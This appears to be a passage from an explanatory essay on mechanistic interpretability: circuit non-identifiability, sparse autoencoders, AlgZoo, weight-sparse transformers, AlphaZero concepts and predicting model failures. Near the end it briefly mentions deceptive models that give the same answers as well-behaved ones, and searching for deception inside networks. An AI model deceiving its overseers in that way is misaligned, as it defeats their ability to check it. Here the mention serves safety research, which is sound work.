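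Suppose we test these explanations by patching either unit from one input into another, and treat any output above 0.5 as a yes. Both explanations then predict the right answer for every possible patch, so we can only distinguish them by looking at the exact output. If we patch $h_1 = 2$ into a run with inputs 0 and 1, the output is 2, as expected if $h_1$ is a count. If $h_1$ only represented "at least one", the output should have been the same whether $h_1$ was 1 or 2.

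A finer measurement is enough in this case, but Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem is widespread even in a small network, where they counted many circuits and algorithms that fit. Sun and Toneva describe the relationship between circuits and algorithms as many-to-many, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa. The problem arises whether researchers start with an algorithm and search for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

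Sutter and colleagues, also in 2025, showed that almost any algorithm can fit a network if the translation between the two is unrestricted. If every input produced a slightly different activation, a sufficiently complicated translation could identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and output whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. The match would be perfect even though the network did not run the algorithm.

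Restricting the translation, for example to fixed directions, rules out such tricks. But the restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and if that assumption is wrong, researchers may overlook a real mechanism. Testing the translation on new inputs helps expose a memorised match, but a translation that contains a general algorithm can still pass.

Sun and Toneva suggest testing whether two models share an explanation, which doesn't require identifying the algorithm first. For each model, they change components that don't seem to matter for the task, producing variants that should work the same way as the original. If the two models share an explanation, each model's internal representations should be about as similar to the other's variants as to its own.

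They tried this on a task where they knew the answer, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with counting methods. All the models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them.

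They then applied the method to the task with John and Mary. Comparisons within the GPT-2 and Pythia families had high average scores, 0.73 in one and 0.92 in the other, whereas comparisons between the families averaged only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. However, the method relied on those studies to identify which components don't matter, and it can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

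### Two accounts of one comparison

Two methods can also give different accounts of the same model. GPT-2 small can complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability largely to neurons in the MLP blocks. Together, these neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier years.

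Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the task with an attribution graph. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on the model, selected the features that mattered most for the sentence about 1711, and varied the starting year. Many of the features favoured later years, as in the original account, but others did not fit that account as neatly. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 promoted years above 60 most strongly, almost regardless of when the war began, and promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11, like an entry in a lookup table. One of the more influential features favoured early years, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

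Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years and was also active at the "and" in "pros and cons". The researchers interpret it as a general representation of opposites, but they based this label on reading examples, and it could fail on other texts, as the labels for BERT's neurons did.

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many prompts, which favours components that work for every year. Goodfire's researchers selected features with a single prompt, which favours features specific to 1711, and they suggest that using more prompts might produce a cleaner circuit. They also measured each feature's effect in isolation, whereas the model always combines many features. The difference in methods may partly explain why one account describes a general comparison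 and the other a collection of special cases. Method could also partly explain other findings that a model uses a "bag of heuristics".

### Why surprising findings need more evidence

The same experimental result should convince us less if the explanation was unlikely to begin with. Suppose that a test accepts 90 per cent of correct explanations and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. If an explanation had an even chance of being right before the test, the probability that it is right after passing is

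$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 82\%$$

If an explanation initially had only a 5 per cent chance of being right, passing one such test raises that to 19 per cent. Passing three raises it to 83 per cent, but only if the tests are independent. Three experiments that use the same prompts and the same dictionary of features aren't independent, because one flaw could affect them all.

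Mistakes are also harder to notice when a mechanism is surprising. If a circuit for addition appeared to carry digits but failed to carry the 1, a researcher would suspect an error. When a network seems to add by rotating points on a circle, the researcher has no familiar procedure to compare it with. Even a precise formula can fail to settle which mechanism the network uses, as the disagreement over the clock and pizza algorithms showed.

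Familiar explanations need checking too, because people readily accept them. The claims that a neuron responds to song titles and that a component stores the position of a name matched what people expected to find, but they were wrong or doubtful.

Barez and colleagues cite several works from 2025 and 2026 that call for higher scientific standards in interpretability, including that claims be reproducible and falsifiable. Their survey proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims, partly because studies have used different tests. They describe the field's standards as still evolving.

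Researchers have to say what they expect before they run an experiment, or the result can't refute their claim. "This feature represents opposites" is too vague, because almost any list of examples can be made to fit. A better claim would specify which new texts should activate the feature, which should not, and how the model's answers should change without it. If researchers also name the most plausible rival explanation, they can choose an input or a patch, like the value of 2 in the small network above, for which the two explanations predict different results.

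## Can a whole model be explained in terms people can follow?

Researchers have explained parts of language models, and nearly all of a few tiny networks that only do addition. Explaining an entire language model is harder for three reasons. Current methods miss many inputs and activations, the models have billions of parameters, and what a model has learned may have no description short enough for a person to follow. Better tools and more computing power should help with the first two problems, but they can't produce a short description if none exists.

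### What the current maps leave out

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did, and the method may fail where the computation is most complicated. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

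Sparse autoencoders left up to 35 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained, but this figure doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model's output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features, then replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

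A larger dictionary would reduce the error but might never eliminate it. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, who now works at Anthropic, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". One reason is that some features are very rare. The autoencoder for GPT-4 trained on 40 billion tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10 billion would have appeared about four times, hardly enough for the autoencoder to learn it.

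Studying neurons directly avoids this reconstruction error, because neurons are the model's own parts. Researchers still have to describe what each neuron does, and anything a description omits leaves a similar gap in the explanation.

### From 32 parameters to billions

Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models is hard to evaluate, because Newsroom America reports it without any calculation and it isn't obvious what it is a percentage of. Someone who counted neurons with a plausible label would get a far higher number. But Hilton's research group, the Alignment Research Center, has published work that shows how strict its idea of understanding is.

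Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, offered as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand larger ones completely. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads the numbers $x_t$ one at a time and updates a short list of activations:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t)$$

After the last number, a third matrix turns $h$ into a score for each position. With $d$ activations and $n$ numbers, the three matrices have $d^2 + d + dn$ parameters, which is 32 for four activations and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen activations and ten numbers. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest network that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group put substantial effort into understanding the 432-parameter network but did not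 succeed. The task is easy, since a programmer would just keep track of the two largest numbers so far.

In a talk on these networks, Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposed a practical test of understanding. Researchers should be able to estimate a network's loss from its weights, without running it on any examples, at least as accurately as someone who spends the same amount of computing power on running it. Sampling is a strong competitor. If a network's true error rate is $p$, then the estimate from $N$ random inputs is typically off by

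$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.2 percentage points. Most circuits that researchers have described can't be compared with this, because nobody has used them to produce a numerical estimate.

*AlgZoo* argues that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. This seems right for Hilton's test, but for other purposes a larger model isn't necessarily harder to understand. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata claims that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. A network with sixteen activations has to use each of them for several purposes, whereas a large one can have a neuron for Colorado. Cammarata and Hilton can both be right, because it is much easier to say what a neuron responds to than to calculate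 how often the whole network will be wrong.

Neel Nanda objected in Hindustan Times that neurons may do something unexpected in combination, even if people can understand each one on its own. This is also a problem of scale, because GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and many more groups of three or four. Most of these combinations surely don't matter, but researchers need a way to find the ones that do without testing them all.

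### When the recipe is the shortest description

Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compressing a trained network's knowledge would apply even if researchers had unlimited time. But there is a short description of how the network came about, which consists of its architecture, its objective, its learning rule and its training data. Anyone who has these and the random starting values can reproduce the weights $\theta$. So if $K(\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights, then

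$$K(\theta) \le |\text{training code}| + |\text{data}| + |\text{random seed}| + \text{constant}$$

The recipe for a model can be very short. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its recipe contains the rules of the game and the training code but no human games, and training produced millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that neuroscientists, too, might make more progress by studying how brains learn and develop than by describing the brains that result.

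But nobody can read this training recipe and say why AlphaZero sacrificed a bishop. To get from the recipe to the move, someone would have to train the network again and run it, and they would end up with the same unexplained weights. A useful explanation therefore has to be quick to apply as well as short, and the recipe for a large model is extremely slow to apply.

The limit on compression also applies only to an exact copy, whereas an explanation can omit details. The five waves in the network that adds modulo 113 explain it well without reproducing every weight. In a language model, though, an omitted detail might be the only trace of a rare but dangerous behaviour. Some researchers hope to adapt renormalisation, which physicists use to move from fine to coarse descriptions, to guarantee a limit on how much the omitted details can affect the model's behaviour.

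### Is full understanding the right goal?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should abandon mechanistic interpretability, because a model that takes up terabytes is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and because years of well-funded work have produced little of practical use. A study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, supports their pessimism. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues investigated how the model selects the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. They found attention heads that seemed to represent an answer's place in the list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

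Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with representations of broad concepts, such as honesty, and study lower-level mechanisms only as needed. A researcher can get a direction for honesty by subtracting averages, as in the rhyme experiments, and use it to monitor or steer the model. This is fast, but steering can change more than the researcher intended. When Anthropic steered features related to gender bias, the model's age bias changed as well.

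Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is doubtful for a different reason. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports a talk from October 2024 in which he said that people will probably never be able to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they may find interesting clues. He hoped instead for systems that reach their answers in steps people can interpret. (He has since served as a senior adviser on the survey by Barez and colleagues, which treats both full understanding and more modest goals as serious research programmes.)

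Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose a more modest goal in 2025. It had found that simple probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Later that year the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends that researchers start from a concrete safety problem, measure their progress on it and use the simplest method that works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nanda calls probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works, and recommends a portfolio of methods. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar change across the field, as researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would do everything.

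The main weakness of this approach is that a probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to think of the danger first. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, argues that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Such understanding should be most valuable when a well-behaved model and a deceptive one would give the same answers. The essay also disputes claims that the ambitious programme has failed, on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match what the model does more exactly.

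Cammarata is even more optimistic. He believes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about, because each explanation constrains the others, as in a crossword. For example, if a neuron receives its main inputs from detectors of wheels, windows and car bodies, it probably detects cars, which makes the neurons that use its output easier to interpret. He expects a search for "deception" to go badly if most of the surrounding neurons are still not understood, because several smaller mechanisms with different implications may contribute to deceptive behaviour.

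This is a good reason to expect progress to speed up, but mistakes can also support one another. In a crossword, two wrong answers can fit together until a third crosses them. Researchers have found that several explanations can fit one circuit, and it isn't known whether adding more of the network would always eliminate the wrong ones. Cammarata suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls the idea highly speculative.

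### Networks built to be read

Researchers can train a network to have fewer connections from the start, instead of trying to untangle an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one computation over many parts.

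For each simple task they tested, the researchers searched for the smallest group of parts, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where the model outputs the matching mark.

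Another circuit determines how many square brackets the model uses to close a nested list. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, so it closes just one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error.

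The researchers estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a fixed number of parameters, making the model sparser also made it less capable. Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between capability and readable circuits, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. Replacing a leading model with a sparse one is therefore impractical at present. Sparse models are more promising as model organisms, simple cases that teach researchers what to look for in other models. The researchers also trained translations between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one, with preliminary success.

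If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes Leo Gao, who led this work, as saying the year before that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

### Can people learn a model's concepts?

Even a short explanation would help little if it relied on concepts people can't learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether chess players could learn concepts from AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays better than any person and did not learn from human games, so it may well use concepts that chess players lack.

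The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with an inferior line it had considered. They then searched for a direction in AlphaZero's activations, involving as few of them as possible, along which positions in the preferred line scored higher than those in the inferior one. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on unseen positions involving it after training on examples. It was new if patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns in human games could.

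Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles about the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, although the size of the improvement varied widely.

The study shows that such transfer is possible, but four players are too few to tell how well it works in general. Each player's performance was also compared with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas human players can't learn.

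It is also hard to call this an explanation, because the grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition of any concept. They may have acquired a skill they can't put into words, much as a child learns to recognise cats. That is enough for playing chess, but an engineer deciding whether a model is safe would want to know what the concept includes and excludes.

One result from medical research was easy to state. In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported a study of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that the lengths of the fragments were an important signal for the model, which they describe as a new class of biomarker for the disease. Laboratories can already measure the length of a DNA fragment, so the concept was familiar and only its use was new. Researchers could therefore test it without the model, in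 a simple classifier and on other patients. More interpretability work can't settle whether fragment length is useful for diagnosis, because that is a clinical question.

### Prediction as a test of explanation

An explanation of a language model may never be complete, but researchers can still test whether it predicts the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the first rule.

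All the models could do the training task, but on new sequences where the two rules gave different answers, some models followed one rule and some the other. A model's attention patterns on familiar sequences often predicted which rule it would follow. If the patterns reflected the nesting, the model usually followed the nesting rule. This sometimes held even when ablation showed that the model didn't need those patterns to apply the rule, so attention patterns could predict the behaviour without causing it.

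In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues, including the Stanford sceptic Chris Potts, tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They first used interventions to locate the internal variables that carry a task's intermediate results. They then made predictions either by checking whether the model had computed these variables in the usual way on a new input, or by training a simple classifier on the variables' values. Methods that ignored causes could also predict well on familiar kinds of input, but those based on causal variables did better when the inputs changed.

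The two results are compatible because a correlation can be enough to make a prediction, even though a cause is more likely to remain useful when circumstances change.

Both studies used tasks whose structure the researchers understood well. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of the test as a competition. The organisers take olympiad problems that a model has solved and create variants of each. One problem, for example, is to find a length in a triangle with given sides. A short program calculates the answer for other sides, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they need. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails on most of the variants, and competitors have to predict this from the model's internal processing and its behaviour on the original problem.

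The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem reached at most 58 per cent accuracy, with a spread of 7.5 percentage points, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69 per cent, with a spread of 10 points. Neither method identifies the reasoning behind the answer, so a competitor who could identify it should do considerably better.

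The hardest predictions are about failures that nobody has seen. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1 per cent chance of including such an input. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the risk anyway. Researchers would look for new structure in the model as it trains, and use each discovery to improve a calculation of how the model behaves. They would combine this calculation with a description of the inputs the model will receive to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that probability. The estimate would not require examples of the failure, but it would depend on an accurate description of the inputs, which is hard to produce when some users deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail.
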